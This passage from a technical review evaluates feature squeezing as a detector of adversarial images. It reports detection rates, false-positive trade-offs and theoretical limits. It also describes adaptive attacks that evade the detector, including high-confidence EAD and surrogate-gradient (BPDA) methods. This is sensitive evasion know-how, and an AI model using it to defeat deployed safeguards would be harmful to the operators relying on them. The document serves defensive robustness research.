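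The accuracy figures for squeezed images help explain these misses. Of the 100 FGSM images, the classifier labelled 15 correctly without squeezing and 38 with the 2-by-2 median filter. Most of the successful examples were therefore still misclassified after smoothing, often with little change in the probabilities. The filter corrected far more of the BIM images, and the detection rate was also higher. Xu and colleagues found the low rates surprising and called for more research into the cause. Sharma and Chen later tested the detector against stronger versions of such attacks.

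*KoALA* (Li and Shoukry, 2025) also found that feature squeezing detects some attacks far better than others, but the order was different. On CIFAR-10, with each pixel changed by at most 2/255, feature squeezing caught 100% of PGD examples, 14% of Carlini-Wagner examples and 5% of FGSM examples. Xu and colleagues had caught nearly all of their Carlini-Wagner examples but only about half of those from BIM, which is PGD without the random start.

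Part of the disagreement may come from how Li and Shoukry calculate the detection rate. They include images that the detector accepted before the attack, whether or not the attack succeeded. If many FGSM and Carlini-Wagner attempts failed under such a tight limit, the detector had little to detect. Li and Shoukry also used feature squeezing as a baseline for their own detector, which caught 69% to 74% of the examples from each attack.

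### Comparisons at a matched false positive rate

MagNet, the rival detector with a trained filter, uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce legitimate images. Xu and colleagues ran it on their own classifiers and test images. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted their thresholds until both methods had the same false positive rate. The detection rates for successful adversarial examples were:

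| Dataset | False positive rate | Feature squeezing | MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.40% | 78.75% | 95.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.28% | 61.88% | 50.46% |

MagNet did better on MNIST and feature squeezing did better on CIFAR-10. The matched false-positive rates correspond to about 2 false alarms among 503 legitimate images and 7 among 548, so a few unusual images determined the thresholds. Xu and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows MagNet can compute gradients through all of it.

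In the same comparison, feature squeezing detected fewer adversarial inputs when it was allowed fewer false positives. On MNIST, cutting the false positive rate from 3.98% to 0.40% lowered the detection rate from 98.15% to 78.75%. On CIFAR-10, cutting the false positive rate from 4.93% to 1.28% lowered the detection rate from 84.53% to 61.88%.

*HAWKEYE* (2019), which proposes a rival detector, describes the same trade-off for attacks of different sizes. When the attack made smaller changes than the threshold had been chosen for, feature squeezing caught only 58% of the examples. Lowering the threshold brought detection back to 90% but raised the false positive rate to 17.9%.

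Published results for feature squeezing therefore mean little without the false positive rate. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) still uses the L1 score with a 2-by-2 median filter as a baseline, but sets the threshold for a false positive rate of 20% on the training images, four times the original target. Detection rates at that threshold aren't comparable with the 84.53% reported in 2018.

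### Inconsistency and low confidence

A much simpler detector would reject every image on which the classifier has low confidence, meaning its largest output probability is small. It would take one run of the classifier instead of three or four. If it caught the same images, the extra runs for squeezing would be unnecessary.

A classifier can have low confidence and a low inconsistency score, or high confidence and a high score. If it gives two classes 0.51 and 0.49 both before and after squeezing, its confidence is low and the score is 0. If it gives the wrong class 0.99 before squeezing and 0.20 afterwards, its confidence on the original image is very high and the score is 1.58.

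Xu and colleagues tuned their attacks for high confidence with a simpler test in mind, a threshold on the classifier's confidence. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's average confidence was 92% on legitimate images and between 97% and 98% on the Carlini-Wagner examples, so a threshold would have been little use against those. Average confidence on the JSMA examples was only 40% to 43%, so a threshold would probably have caught many of them without any squeezing.

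In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) applied six mild changes to each image: a 2-degree rotation, slightly higher brightness, slightly higher contrast, faint noise, a light blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score is the average of two numbers: the share of the six copies that keep the original label, and 1 minus the average change in the largest probability.

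Unlike the inconsistency score of feature squeezing, Kalita and Singh's measure averages over the copies instead of taking the maximum, and it ignores most of the probability vector. If a two-class prediction changes from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9, the largest probability stays the same, but the L1 score is 1.6. Their results therefore apply to feature squeezing only by analogy. Kalita and Singh also tried a version based on half the L1 distance and found it only slightly better at identifying errors on clean images.

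#### Why consistency often repeats confidence

Their theory starts from the margin, the gap between the largest logit and the second largest. A label can flip only if some other class makes up the whole gap, so the fall in the leading logit and the rise in its rival's logit must together at least equal the margin. For a given overall change in the logits, measured by L2, these two movements add up to the most when they are equal in size. If γ is the margin and Δ the vector of logit changes, a flip therefore requires

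γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖₂

If the two logits are 5 and 2, the margin is 3. The smallest L2 change that brings them to a tie, where the prediction flips, lowers the first by 1.5 and raises the second by 1.5. The size of this change is about 2.12, which is the margin divided by √2.

The original prediction already gives the margin, so testing extra copies of an image can add information about whether its label is right only through Δ, the change in the logits. Suppose that, among images with the same original logits, Δ has the same distribution for wrong and correct predictions. Kalita and Singh prove that, in this case, no score built from label flips and confidence changes can identify errors better than the best score based on the original logits alone.

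They tested this condition by sorting unattacked images into ten bands by margin and checking whether, within a band, the logits of wrongly labelled images moved further than those of correctly labelled ones. The ROC-AUC was 0.515, barely better than guessing. The images that flipped mostly had small margins, so a confidence score would have flagged them anyway.

The same inequality gives a guarantee that an image's label will survive the six changes, and it doesn't require computing the changed copies of that image. On 1,000 unlabelled calibration images, Kalita and Singh recorded √2 times the largest logit movement for each image and sorted the results. For a risk of at most 5%, they took the 951st smallest value and certified any new image whose margin exceeded it. The labels of certified images changed far less often than the guarantee allows, in at most 0.3% of cases in any of 84 runs.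 But the method certified only 23.2% of images overall, and 1.2% of CIFAR-10 images for convolutional networks. It also assumes that new images come from the same source as the calibration images, which is not true of images that an attacker has altered.

#### Clean and corrupted images

On clean images, confidence predicted errors better than the consistency score did. For convolutional networks with a newly trained final layer, confidence separated correct from wrong predictions with a ROC-AUC of 0.876, compared with 0.819 for the consistency score. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch, the figures were 0.920 and 0.904. Computing the consistency score also made classification 8 to 15 times slower.

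*Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap for feature squeezing itself. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, confidence scored 0.87 and feature squeezing 0.85 with one network, and 0.90 and 0.86 with another.

The consistency score did better where something had distorted the original prediction. Kalita and Singh tested 19 kinds of corruption on CIFAR-10 images. The score identified errors better than the margin on images with any of the four kinds of added noise, by 0.05 to 0.11 in ROC-AUC, but worse on blurred images, by about 0.04. For noisy images, the most useful comparison was between predictions before and after blurring alone, which reached a ROC-AUC of 0.878, against 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes part of the noise, so a prediction that changes afterwards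 probably depended on that noise, and feature squeezing relies on the same effect.

This advantage is hard to use without knowing the corruption in advance. Kalita and Singh trained a model to combine consistency with confidence. The gain in ROC-AUC was 0.13 when they trained it on labelled images with the same noise, 0.067 with other types of noise, and 0.009 with clean images only.

Images unlike the training data can also produce inconsistent predictions. Capelli and colleagues took two networks trained on CIFAR-100 and showed them photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the CIFAR-100 classes. Feature squeezing separated these photographs from ordinary CIFAR-100 images with ROC-AUCs of 0.86 for one network and 0.94 for the other. An operator therefore can't tell from a high score alone whether an image came from an attacker or is merely unfamiliar.

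#### Static attacks

Against attacks that push up the classifier's confidence, the difference is much larger. Kalita and Singh ran PGD on 14 CIFAR-10 networks, with no attempt to evade the consistency check. These are the ROC-AUCs for separating attacked images from clean ones:

| Largest change per pixel | Consistency score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.83 | 0.370 |
| 4/255 | 0.80 | 0.105 |
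| 8/255 | 0.73 | 0.023 |

A ROC-AUC below 0.5 means that attacked images usually received higher confidence than clean ones, so rejecting unconfident images would be worse than rejecting images at random. But the comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the consistency score, because a detector that rejected unusually confident images would have a higher ROC-AUC at both 4/255 (1 − 0.105 = 0.895) and 8/255 (0.977). An attacker could easily evade such a detector by stopping at a lower confidence, and the detector would also reject the clean images on which the classifier is most confident.

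The consistency score's performance also depends on which change is applied to the image. With faint noise as the only change, its ROC-AUC was 0.583 at 2/255, little better than guessing, and fell to 0.061 at 8/255. Faint noise apparently leaves these attacks intact, while several of the other changes partly undo them. Comparing the network's internal representations of the original and changed images worked better than comparing its outputs, with ROC-AUCs between 0.89 and 0.94.

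Capelli and colleagues' tests of feature squeezing fit this pattern. The classifier misclassified their BIM and PGD examples with high confidence, and detection by confidence was little better than chance, with ROC-AUCs from 0.50 to 0.56. Feature squeezing reached 0.81 to 0.91. Their Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool examples barely crossed into the wrong class, and both methods detected them well, with ROC-AUCs of 0.93 to 0.96 for confidence and 0.89 to 0.97 for feature squeezing. For such barely successful attacks, squeezing added little to the confidence score, which requires only a single run of the classifier.

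#### An adaptive attack on consistency

Kalita and Singh also tried an adaptive attacker, who uses PGD to make the label wrong while keeping the prediction stable under the six changes. A weight λ sets how much stability counts. JPEG compression has no usable gradient, so the attack uses a surrogate gradient for that step. The detection columns give the ROC-AUC for separating clean images from all attacked ones.

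| λ | Wrong labels, 4/255 | Detection, 4/255 | Wrong labels, 8/255 | Detection, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 0.81 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.67 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.09 | 9% | 0.05 |

At λ = 5, the attacked images became more stable than clean ones and detection collapsed. Kalita and Singh conclude that an attacker can evade the detector, but only by giving up most of the attack's success. The classifier still labelled more than 90% of those images correctly, so an operator would lose little by accepting them. The middle row is more worrying because, at 4/255, the attacker still fooled the classifier on 70% of images, while detection fell from 0.81 to 0.67.

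These figures don't include the joint success rate. Among the attacked images, the consistency score still separated wrong labels from correct ones with ROC-AUCs of 0.79 to 0.87 at every value of λ, so the images that fooled the classifier still tended to be less stable. But the attack used a single objective and 20 steps on four networks, and Kalita and Singh warn that a stronger attack might achieve both aims at once.

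## What tests against fixed attacks can show

The argument for the detector has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Squeezing an adversarial example undoes the attacker's change, so the prediction changes a lot.
2. Squeezing a legitimate image hardly changes the prediction.
3. A large inconsistency score therefore marks an attack, and the operator can trust the label of an image with a small score.

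Xu and colleagues tested both premises on sample images, but a sample is much better evidence about legitimate images than about attacks. The source of legitimate images doesn't react to the detector, so if the detector rejects 5% of them in a test, it will reject about 5% of later ones from the same source. Attackers choose which adversarial examples to submit, and they can reuse any method that gets past the detector. Even among the attacks in the original CIFAR-10 tests, an attacker would do best to choose FGSM, because the detector caught only about a fifth of its successful examples.

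An operator can trust a small score only if squeezing undoes every adversarial example the attacker can produce. In the experiments, squeezing undid most of the examples that eleven attacks produced at fixed settings. An attack that evades the detector proves that the detector fails on that image, but a failed attack proves much less, because a better attack may succeed on the same image.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten recent detection methods, each relying on a supposed difference between adversarial and natural images. They concluded that the properties people had thought intrinsic to adversarial examples were not. Many of the detectors missed adversarial examples even when the attacker knew nothing about the defence. Sensitivity to squeezing could likewise be a property of particular attacks rather than of adversarial examples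 in general.

### Why barely successful attacks are easy to undo

An attack that minimises distortion stops once it succeeds. With the confidence parameter κ at 0, the Carlini-Wagner attack ends at the decision boundary, where the logits of the wrong class and the correct class are equal. Squeezing then moves the image in a direction the attacker did not choose. Most photographs keep their label under mild squeezing, so the correct class probably surrounds them in most directions, and the attack has found one of the few in which a small change alters the label. A change that doesn't continue in that direction will usually restore the correct label.

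An image deeper inside the wrong class is harder for squeezing to return to the correct class. Suppose a classifier has two classes and squeezing reduces the wrong class's lead in logits by 15. If the lead was 10, the wrong class ends up 5 behind, its probability falls from 0.99995 to 0.007, and the inconsistency score is 1.99. If the lead was 30, the wrong class is still 15 ahead, and the score is below 0.000001. In practice squeezing won't remove the same amount in both cases, but the example shows that the classifier's confidence before squeezing, which was above 99.99% for both images, reveals little about how much squeezing will change the prediction.

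If a two-class model is almost certain of the wrong class before squeezing, an attacker can stay below the MNIST detection threshold of 0.0029 by keeping that class's logit at least about 6.5 ahead after squeezing. Under the CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.1402, the attacker can avoid detection even if the wrong class trails by about 0.3.

Attacks that end at the boundary are the easiest to undo, but not always the easiest to detect. At the boundary between two classes, the wrong class has a probability of 0.5. Even if squeezing restores the correct class with certainty, the score is 1.0, too low for the CIFAR-10 detector to reject the image. The original results show signs of this. On CIFAR-10, the 2-by-2 median filter restored the correct label for 83% of DeepFool images and 87% of next-class Carlini-Wagner L2 images, but the joint detector caught 77% of the successful DeepFool examples and all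 of the Carlini-Wagner ones. The classifier's average confidence was 73% on the DeepFool images and 98% on the Carlini-Wagner images.

The joint detector has no separate check to reject such low-confidence examples. It best detects attacks that give the wrong class a probability near 1 but only a modest lead in logits. Attacks with κ = 10, the setting used in the original experiments according to Sharma and Chen, come close to this.

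### Raising the strength of existing attacks

Sharma and Chen tested feature squeezing against static attacks designed to make the classifier more confident in the wrong class. They used the classifiers, squeezers and thresholds from the original MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments, with 100 random test images from each dataset. None of the attacks included the squeezers or the inconsistency score in its objective. They raised the confidence parameter κ in two attacks and the distortion limit ε in a third.

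One of the attacks was the elastic-net attack, EAD, which generalises the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack. It searches for the image x′ that minimises

c · f(x′) + β · ‖x′ − x‖₁ + ‖x′ − x‖₂²

Here f is the Carlini-Wagner penalty, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. With β = 0, this is the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack. Sharma and Chen set β to 0.01 on MNIST and 0.001 on CIFAR-10. For each image they tried nine values of c and ran 1,000 iterations per value.

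The L1 term raises the penalty on small changes proportionally more than on large ones. When a pixel has changed by an amount z, the penalty for changing it further grows at a rate of 2z under the squared L2 term alone, and at 2z + β with the L1 term added. For β = 0.01, the L1 term raises this rate sixfold at z = 0.001, from 0.002 to 0.012, but only from 1.00 to 1.01 at z = 0.5. The attack therefore drops many tiny changes and relies on fewer, larger ones.

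The table gives their results for untargeted attacks. The success columns show the joint success rate, and L1 and L2 are average distortions.

| Dataset | κ | Carlini-Wagner success | L1 | L2 | EAD success | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0% | 21.05 | 1.96 | 24% | 11.44 | 2.29 |
| MNIST | 20 | 15% | 27.21 | 2.47 | 80% | 15.26 | 2.77 |
| MNIST | 30 | 64% | 34.30 | 3.02 | 95% | 20.17 | 3.26 |
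| MNIST | 40 | 87% | 42.04 | 3.59 | 97% | 26.50 | 3.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32% | 10.51 | 0.27 | 46% | 6.37 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 78% | 28.80 | 0.71 | 78% | 18.94 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 96% | 59.32 | 1.42 | 94% | 42.36 | 1.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70 | 100% | 120.2 | 2.83 | 100% | 83.14 | 2.67 |

A joint success rate of 96% means the detector caught at most 4% of the images. Part of the gain on CIFAR-10 came from using untargeted attacks, which required no extra strength. Xu and colleagues had run the Carlini-Wagner attacks only with chosen target classes. At κ = 10, Sharma and Chen's targeted versions never evaded the CIFAR-10 detector, but the untargeted version evaded it on 32% of the images.

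Targeted attacks needed a higher κ. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner attack towards the least likely class succeeded on 6% of images at κ = 30 and on 94% at κ = 50.

EAD's advantage is clearest on MNIST. At κ = 20, it evaded the detector on 80% of the images with an L2 distortion of 2.77, while the Carlini-Wagner attack evaded it on 64% with a distortion of 3.02. The 1-bit filter probably explains this. It erases every change that doesn't move a pixel across the cutoff at 0.5, so an attack that makes fewer, larger changes loses less of its distortion to the filter. On CIFAR-10, much smaller changes can survive rounding to 5 bits, and the two attacks were about equally successful at κ = 30 and above.

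The third attack was iterative FGSM, in ten steps of ε/10. It keeps increasing the classifier's loss, within the limit ε, even after the image crosses the decision boundary, so a larger ε usually takes the image deeper into the wrong class. Sharma and Chen raised ε from the original values of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.008 on CIFAR-10, and reported the lowest value that gave the highest success rate. On CIFAR-10 the untargeted attack succeeded on all 100 images at an ε of 0.07, about 18 levels on the 256-level pixel scale, and the targeted attacks at 0.3. On MNIST the untargeted attack needed an ε of 0.9 to succeed on every image.

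#### Whether the examples still count

An attacker who can change an image without limit can always succeed, for example by replacing a picture of a cat with one of a truck, so the strength of these results depends on how much the images changed. Sharma and Chen judge that EAD examples have "minimal visual distortion" even at high κ, and they print random samples so readers can check. They concede that the MNIST images from iterative FGSM are clearly distorted. They did not ask independent viewers to label the images.

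The stronger attacks stay within the range of L2 distortion that Xu and colleagues tested in their original experiments. On MNIST, EAD at κ = 30 had an average L2 distortion of 3.26. Xu and colleagues had accepted examples with larger averages, such as 4.76 for BIM and 4.54 for the next-class Carlini-Wagner L0 attack. On CIFAR-10, the untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack at κ = 50 had an L2 distortion of 1.42, compared with 2.10 for the original L0 examples and 4.95 for those from JSMA.

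The attacks on MNIST look much weaker when measured by L-infinity, the largest change to any pixel. Wherever the Carlini-Wagner attack or EAD evaded the MNIST detector at all, that change averaged at least 0.66. An operator who cares only about changes of up to 0.3, the limit in the original FGSM and BIM tests, can learn little from these attacks. The same objection doesn't apply to the CIFAR-10 results, because an ε of 0.07 was enough to evade that detector every time.

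### Independent tests of the detector

Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues re-ran feature squeezing and seven other detectors for their review, *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*. They used the original combinations of squeezers for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and used half of the test data to set the threshold for a 5% false positive rate. They also tested on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. All attacks were untargeted and static, and they counted only successful ones.

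Averaged over attacks that used the classifier's gradients, feature squeezing detected 94.6% on MNIST, 43.9% on CIFAR-10, 35.1% on SVHN and 28.6% on Tiny-ImageNet. The original average on CIFAR-10 was 84.5%. Much of the gap comes from the choice of attacks, since six of the original eleven were Carlini-Wagner attacks, while the review relied mostly on PGD, BIM and FGSM at several strengths. An average over attacks depends on which attacks the experimenter includes, so the results for individual attacks are more informative. For CIFAR-10 they were:

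| Attack | Distortion limits | Detection rates |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L1 | 5, 10, 15 | 75.6%, 70.7%, 56.6% |
| PGD, L2 | 0.25, 0.3125, 0.5 | 73.6%, 67.1%, 45.4% |
| PGD, L-infinity | 8/255, 16/255 | 8.2%, 0.2% |
| BIM | 8/255, 16/255 | 8.7%, 0.3% |
| FGSM | 8/255, 16/255, 32/255 | 29.3%, 35.3%, 32.8% |

For every iterative attack in the table, detection falls as the perturbation limit rises. At 16/255, the detector rejected 0.2% of the PGD examples and 5.07% of the legitimate images, a rate about 25 times as high. Detection of FGSM examples doesn't fall steadily, perhaps because a single large step doesn't reliably move an image deeper into the wrong class.

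Aldahdooh and colleagues also ran Carlini-Wagner attacks that minimise L-infinity. The zero-confidence version stops at the decision boundary. The detector caught 56% of its CIFAR-10 examples, compared with at least 98% of Xu and colleagues' more confident ones. A wrong-class probability near 0.5 would explain the lower rate. Against a high-confidence version, the detector caught 68% of CIFAR-10 examples at a limit of 8/255 and 44% at 16/255. On MNIST, it caught nearly all the high-confidence examples, even at 128/255, a limit that lets any pixel cross the 1-bit filter's cutoff.

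HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the classifier's decisions and not its gradients, moves an image to the decision boundary. Feature squeezing detected 84% of its examples on CIFAR-10, 94% on SVHN and 49% on Tiny-ImageNet. It also detected more BIM examples when the attacker computed them on a similar classifier and transferred them to the real one. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it detected 54% of the transferred examples, compared with 9% of those computed on the real classifier. Transferred examples probably end up less far into the wrong class because the attacker optimised them for a different boundary.

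One attack in the review shifts and rotates the image until the classifier gets it wrong, instead of altering individual pixel values. Feature squeezing caught 77% of these examples on MNIST but only 22% on CIFAR-10. Squeezing rounds or smooths pixel values, which cannot reverse a rotation.

Comparing feature squeezing with the other seven detectors is harder because their false positive rates and training differed. NIC, which checks patterns of activity in every layer of the network, averaged 78.7% on CIFAR-10, but at a false positive rate of 10.1%. MagNet averaged 10.1% at a false positive rate of 0.8%. Two detectors had trained on the same attack used to test them, and a third had trained on PGD examples. Feature squeezing had no such training, so its position in the middle of the CIFAR-10 results is weak evidence of its merit.

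Squeezing did worse as a repair in a test on images of bone fractures in *A Comprehensive Review of Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning* (2024), where only 14% of the adversarial images kept their original prediction after squeezing. For an attack called Simba, however, the average difference from the original image was 0.010 before squeezing and 0.232 afterwards. Squeezing therefore left the images about 23 times as far from the originals as the attack had, and may have removed detail that the classifier needed. *Protego* (2025), which proposes a detector for vision transformers, concludes that earlier detectors, including feature squeezing, generalise poorly and are weak against adaptive attacks.

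### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Anyone who reads a high detection rate against fixed attacks as a claim about every possible attack within some distance is also making a claim about classification. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that a detector robust at distance ε can be used to build a classifier robust at distance ε/2.

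In his definition, a detector either labels an image or rejects it. It is robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within ε. Rejecting the unaltered x counts as a failure, so a detector that rejects everything is not robust.

The classifier must label every image it receives, including one that an attacker has moved by up to ε/2. It works as follows:

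1. Run the detector on the received image. If the detector accepts it, output the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects it, search all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and output that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, output a random label.

To see why this works, let ε be 1, so that the attacker can move x by at most 0.5. Step 2 searches all images within 0.5 of the received one. These include x, which the detector accepts, so the search always finds an accepted image. Any image it finds is within 0.5 of the received image, which is within 0.5 of x, so by the triangle inequality it is at most 1 away from x. A detector robust at distance 1 cannot accept a wrong label there, so the label must be correct. An image accepted in step 1 is within 0.5 of x, so its label must also be correct.

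Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes. A code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many by choosing the nearest valid message.

Nobody could run this classifier in practice. Even if each pixel of an MNIST digit could change by at most one intensity level up or down, the search would cover up to 3^784 images, a number with 375 digits. For a neural network, even a more efficient search is an intractable optimisation problem.

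Conversely, a defender can turn a classifier robust at ε/2 into a similarly slow detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an image if the classifier gives any other image within ε/2 a different label, so it also rejects legitimate images on which the classifier isn't robust. If computing time is unlimited, the option to reject therefore at most doubles the distance at which a defense can be robust.

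#### What high detection rates would imply

Tramèr argues that the classifier built from a detector would be a major achievement even if it were too slow to use, because nobody knows how to turn extra computing time into robustness. Existing evidence suggests that a lack of training data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does, and his construction needs no more data than the detector did. A detector that implies a classifier far better than any known one is therefore either a major breakthrough or, more probably, less robust than its results suggest, though he doesn't claim to have proved which.

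He applied this test to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier much more robust than the best existing one. Most had been tested only against fixed attacks, and he treated those results as estimates of the worst case. By contrast, the results for certified defences, whose guarantees hold against every attack within the limit, agreed closely with the theorem. On CIFAR-10, the best certified detector he cites reached 37% at 8/255, and a certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255.

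Feature squeezing is among the 12. For ImageNet, Tramèr derives a robust accuracy of at least 67% at an L2 distance of 1.0, while the best classifier he cites reaches 54% at a distance of 0.5. He calculates such bounds by subtracting the classifier's ordinary error, the false positive rate and the share of missed attacks from 100%. The 67% seems to rest on top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the true class is among the five most probable. With the overall detection results from the original paper, the bound is 66% using the top-5 accuracy of 88.25%, but only 46% using the top-1 accuracy of 68.36%. The bound is pessimistic because the errors may overlap, but the original ImageNet results may not imply a breakthrough.

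On MNIST, the same calculation gives about 94%. If that held against every L-infinity change of up to 0.3, it would imply that a classifier with 94% robust accuracy at 0.15 exists. Tramèr's comparison includes an adversarially trained network that reaches 94% at 0.25, so the theorem gives no reason to doubt the MNIST detector for changes of up to 0.3.

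## Attacks that optimise against the squeezers

An adaptive attacker looks for an image x′, as close as possible to the original x, that gets a wrong label and whose largest inconsistency score does not exceed the threshold T. If g is the classifier's probability vector, y the correct label and s₁, s₂ and so on the squeezers, the attacker minimises

‖x′ − x‖, subject to argmax g(x′) ≠ y and maxᵢ ‖g(x′) − g(sᵢ(x′))‖₁ ≤ T

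Gradient-based attacks usually replace such conditions with penalties. A natural choice is to add the inconsistency scores to the Carlini-Wagner L2 objective:

‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′) + k · Σᵢ ‖g(x′) − g(sᵢ(x′))‖₁

Here f is the Carlini-Wagner penalty for not yet reaching a wrong label, and c and k set the weight of each penalty. With k = 0 this is the ordinary static attack. The sum can replace the maximum because no score is negative, so if the scores add up to less than T, the largest is also below T. Minimising the sum also puts pressure on every score at once, whereas the maximum depends on only one squeezer at any step.

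The two conditions are compatible. If the classifier gives the same wrong class a probability near 1 for the image and for all its squeezed copies, the label is wrong and every score is near 0. Suppose an attacked MNIST image gets 0.9995 for the wrong digit before squeezing, 0.9990 after rounding and 0.9992 after smoothing, with the remaining probability on one other digit. The scores are 0.0010 and 0.0006, both below even the strict MNIST threshold of 0.0029, so the detector accepts the image. The attacker therefore has to fool the classifier on several versions of one image at the same time.

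### Getting a gradient through rounding

To calculate how a pixel affects the loss through a squeezer, the attacker multiplies how fast the loss changes with the squeezed pixel by how fast the squeezed pixel changes with the original one. For rounding, the second number is zero almost everywhere. The 1-bit filter turns both 0.30 and 0.31 into 0, for example, so the product is zero even if the loss is very sensitive to the squeezed pixel. At the cutoff of 0.5, the output jumps and has no derivative. The attacker therefore can't use the gradient to choose which pixels to move across the cutoff.

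Median filters don't cause this problem. Their output is always the value of one pixel in the window, so the gradient passes unchanged to that pixel and is zero for the others. Warren He and colleagues only had to write their own median filter because TensorFlow, which they used, didn't include one.

A zero gradient blocks one way of searching for adversarial examples but doesn't remove them, and researchers have found three other ways to search.

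#### Restarts with a check after each step

Warren He and colleagues removed the rounding step and ran the usual L2 attack on the remaining network. After every step, they rounded the current image and checked whether the classifier got the rounded version wrong. They repeated the search from several random perturbations of the original image and kept the successful result closest to the original.

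Nothing in this search steers it towards images that survive rounding. He and colleagues say that they relied on the optimiser "stumbling across" such images, and that the method is not guaranteed to succeed.

#### Gumbel-Softmax reparameterisation

Their appendix describes a more direct method. The attacker gives each pixel a probability distribution over the permitted levels and adjusts the distributions instead of the pixel values. At 1 bit, a pixel might start with a 0.9 probability of being black and 0.1 of being white. The attack draws an image from these distributions and runs the classifier on it. Gumbel-Softmax provides a usable gradient from the drawn image back to the probabilities, so the probability of white goes up if a white pixel would help the attack.

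Every image drawn this way already has the reduced bit depth, so its distortion includes the effect of rounding the original. At 1 bit on MNIST, the average L2 distortion was 7.49, compared with 2.57 from rounding alone. At 7 bits it was 5.63, compared with 0.03. He and colleagues say the distortion was not much larger than the minimum that rounding requires, which is true of their CIFAR-10 result at 3 bits (2.32 against 2.27) but not of their MNIST results.

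Rounding an already rounded image changes nothing, so its inconsistency score for the rounding squeezer is exactly 0. He and colleagues didn't exploit this. The published CIFAR-10 detector rounds to 5 bits, where neighbouring levels are 0.032 apart. An attacker who rounds an image to 5 bits moves no pixel value by more than 0.016, which adds an L2 distortion of about 0.5 if the values are evenly spread. If all further changes are whole steps of 0.032, the rounding score stays at 0 and the attacker only has to evade the other two squeezers, which are smoothing filters.

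#### Surrogate gradients

The third method has become the standard one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call it backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. When the attack runs the classifier, it applies the real rounding. When it computes the gradient, it pretends that rounding returned the image unchanged, so that the missing derivative becomes 1. A defender designs a squeezer so that s(x) is close to x, which is what makes the pretence reasonable. The gradient of the loss J is then

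∇ₓ J(s(x)) ≈ ∇J, evaluated at s(x)

The 1-bit filter turns a pixel with the value 0.45 into 0. If the classifier's gradient at the rounded image indicates that a brighter pixel would help the attack, the attack might raise the pixel by 0.02 per step, to 0.47, 0.49 and 0.51. The first two steps don't change the rounded image, but the third turns the pixel white. If the attack had used the true gradient, which is zero because of the rounding, the pixel would have stayed at 0.45.

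Because each step is only roughly right, the attack often needs more steps. It must also use the real rounding when it runs the classifier. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation there too, the attack became many times less effective against one defence and useless against another.

They used surrogate gradients against bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, two of five image transformations that another group had proposed as defences for ImageNet classifiers. Their attacks on the five transformations reached the chosen target class every time and cut the accuracy of the strongest defence to 0%. *Feature Distillation* also reports that bit-depth reduction gave no protection against the surrogate-gradient attack. In both cases the defender classified only the transformed image and didn't compare predictions.

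The paper on surrogate gradients appeared in February 2018, the same month as the revised paper on feature squeezing. Athalye and colleagues trace the basic technique to the straight-through estimator, a method from 2013, but neither He and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues used it in the experiments that follow.

### Evading single squeezers

In the conclusion of their May 2017 note, Xu and colleagues warned that their success "does not mean that effective adversarial methods do not exist". Warren He and colleagues published such attacks, all untargeted, a month later. They drew 100 random test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, dropped those the classifier got wrong, and used the network architectures from the original experiments.

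They began with systems that apply one squeezer and classify only the result. To attack rounding, they used restarts with a check after each step. To attack smoothing, they included the median filter in the network and followed its gradient. These attacks succeeded on every image in each configuration below except 2-bit rounding on MNIST, where they succeeded on 99%.

| Dataset | Squeezer | Average L2 distortion |
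|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 1.38 |
| MNIST | 3-bit | 1.43 |
| MNIST | 2-bit | 1.69 |
| MNIST | 1-bit | 3.86 |
| MNIST | Median 2×2 | 1.57 |
| MNIST | Median 3×3 | 1.29 |
| MNIST | Median 5×5 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 0.214 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3-bit | 0.945 |
| CIFAR-10 | Median 2×2 | 0.205 |

Only coarse rounding made the attack noticeably harder. The 1-bit filter nearly tripled the distortion the attack needed on MNIST, and the 3-bit filter more than quadrupled it on CIFAR-10. Even then, the CIFAR-10 images changed only slightly. An L2 distortion of 0.945, spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a 32-by-32-pixel colour image, changes each value by about four steps on the 256-level scale.

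The 2-by-2 median filter was the best single squeezer against static attacks on CIFAR-10, with a detection rate of 83.6%. When the attacker included the filter in the optimisation, the attack required a distortion of 0.205, slightly less than with no filter, so the filter's benefit depended almost entirely on the attacker not knowing about it.

On MNIST, the largest window helped the attacker, probably because it damages the digits. A straight stroke two pixels wide fills at most 10 of the 25 pixels in a 5-by-5 window, so the median is black and the filter deletes the stroke. A small perturbation is then enough to make the classifier misclassify what is left.

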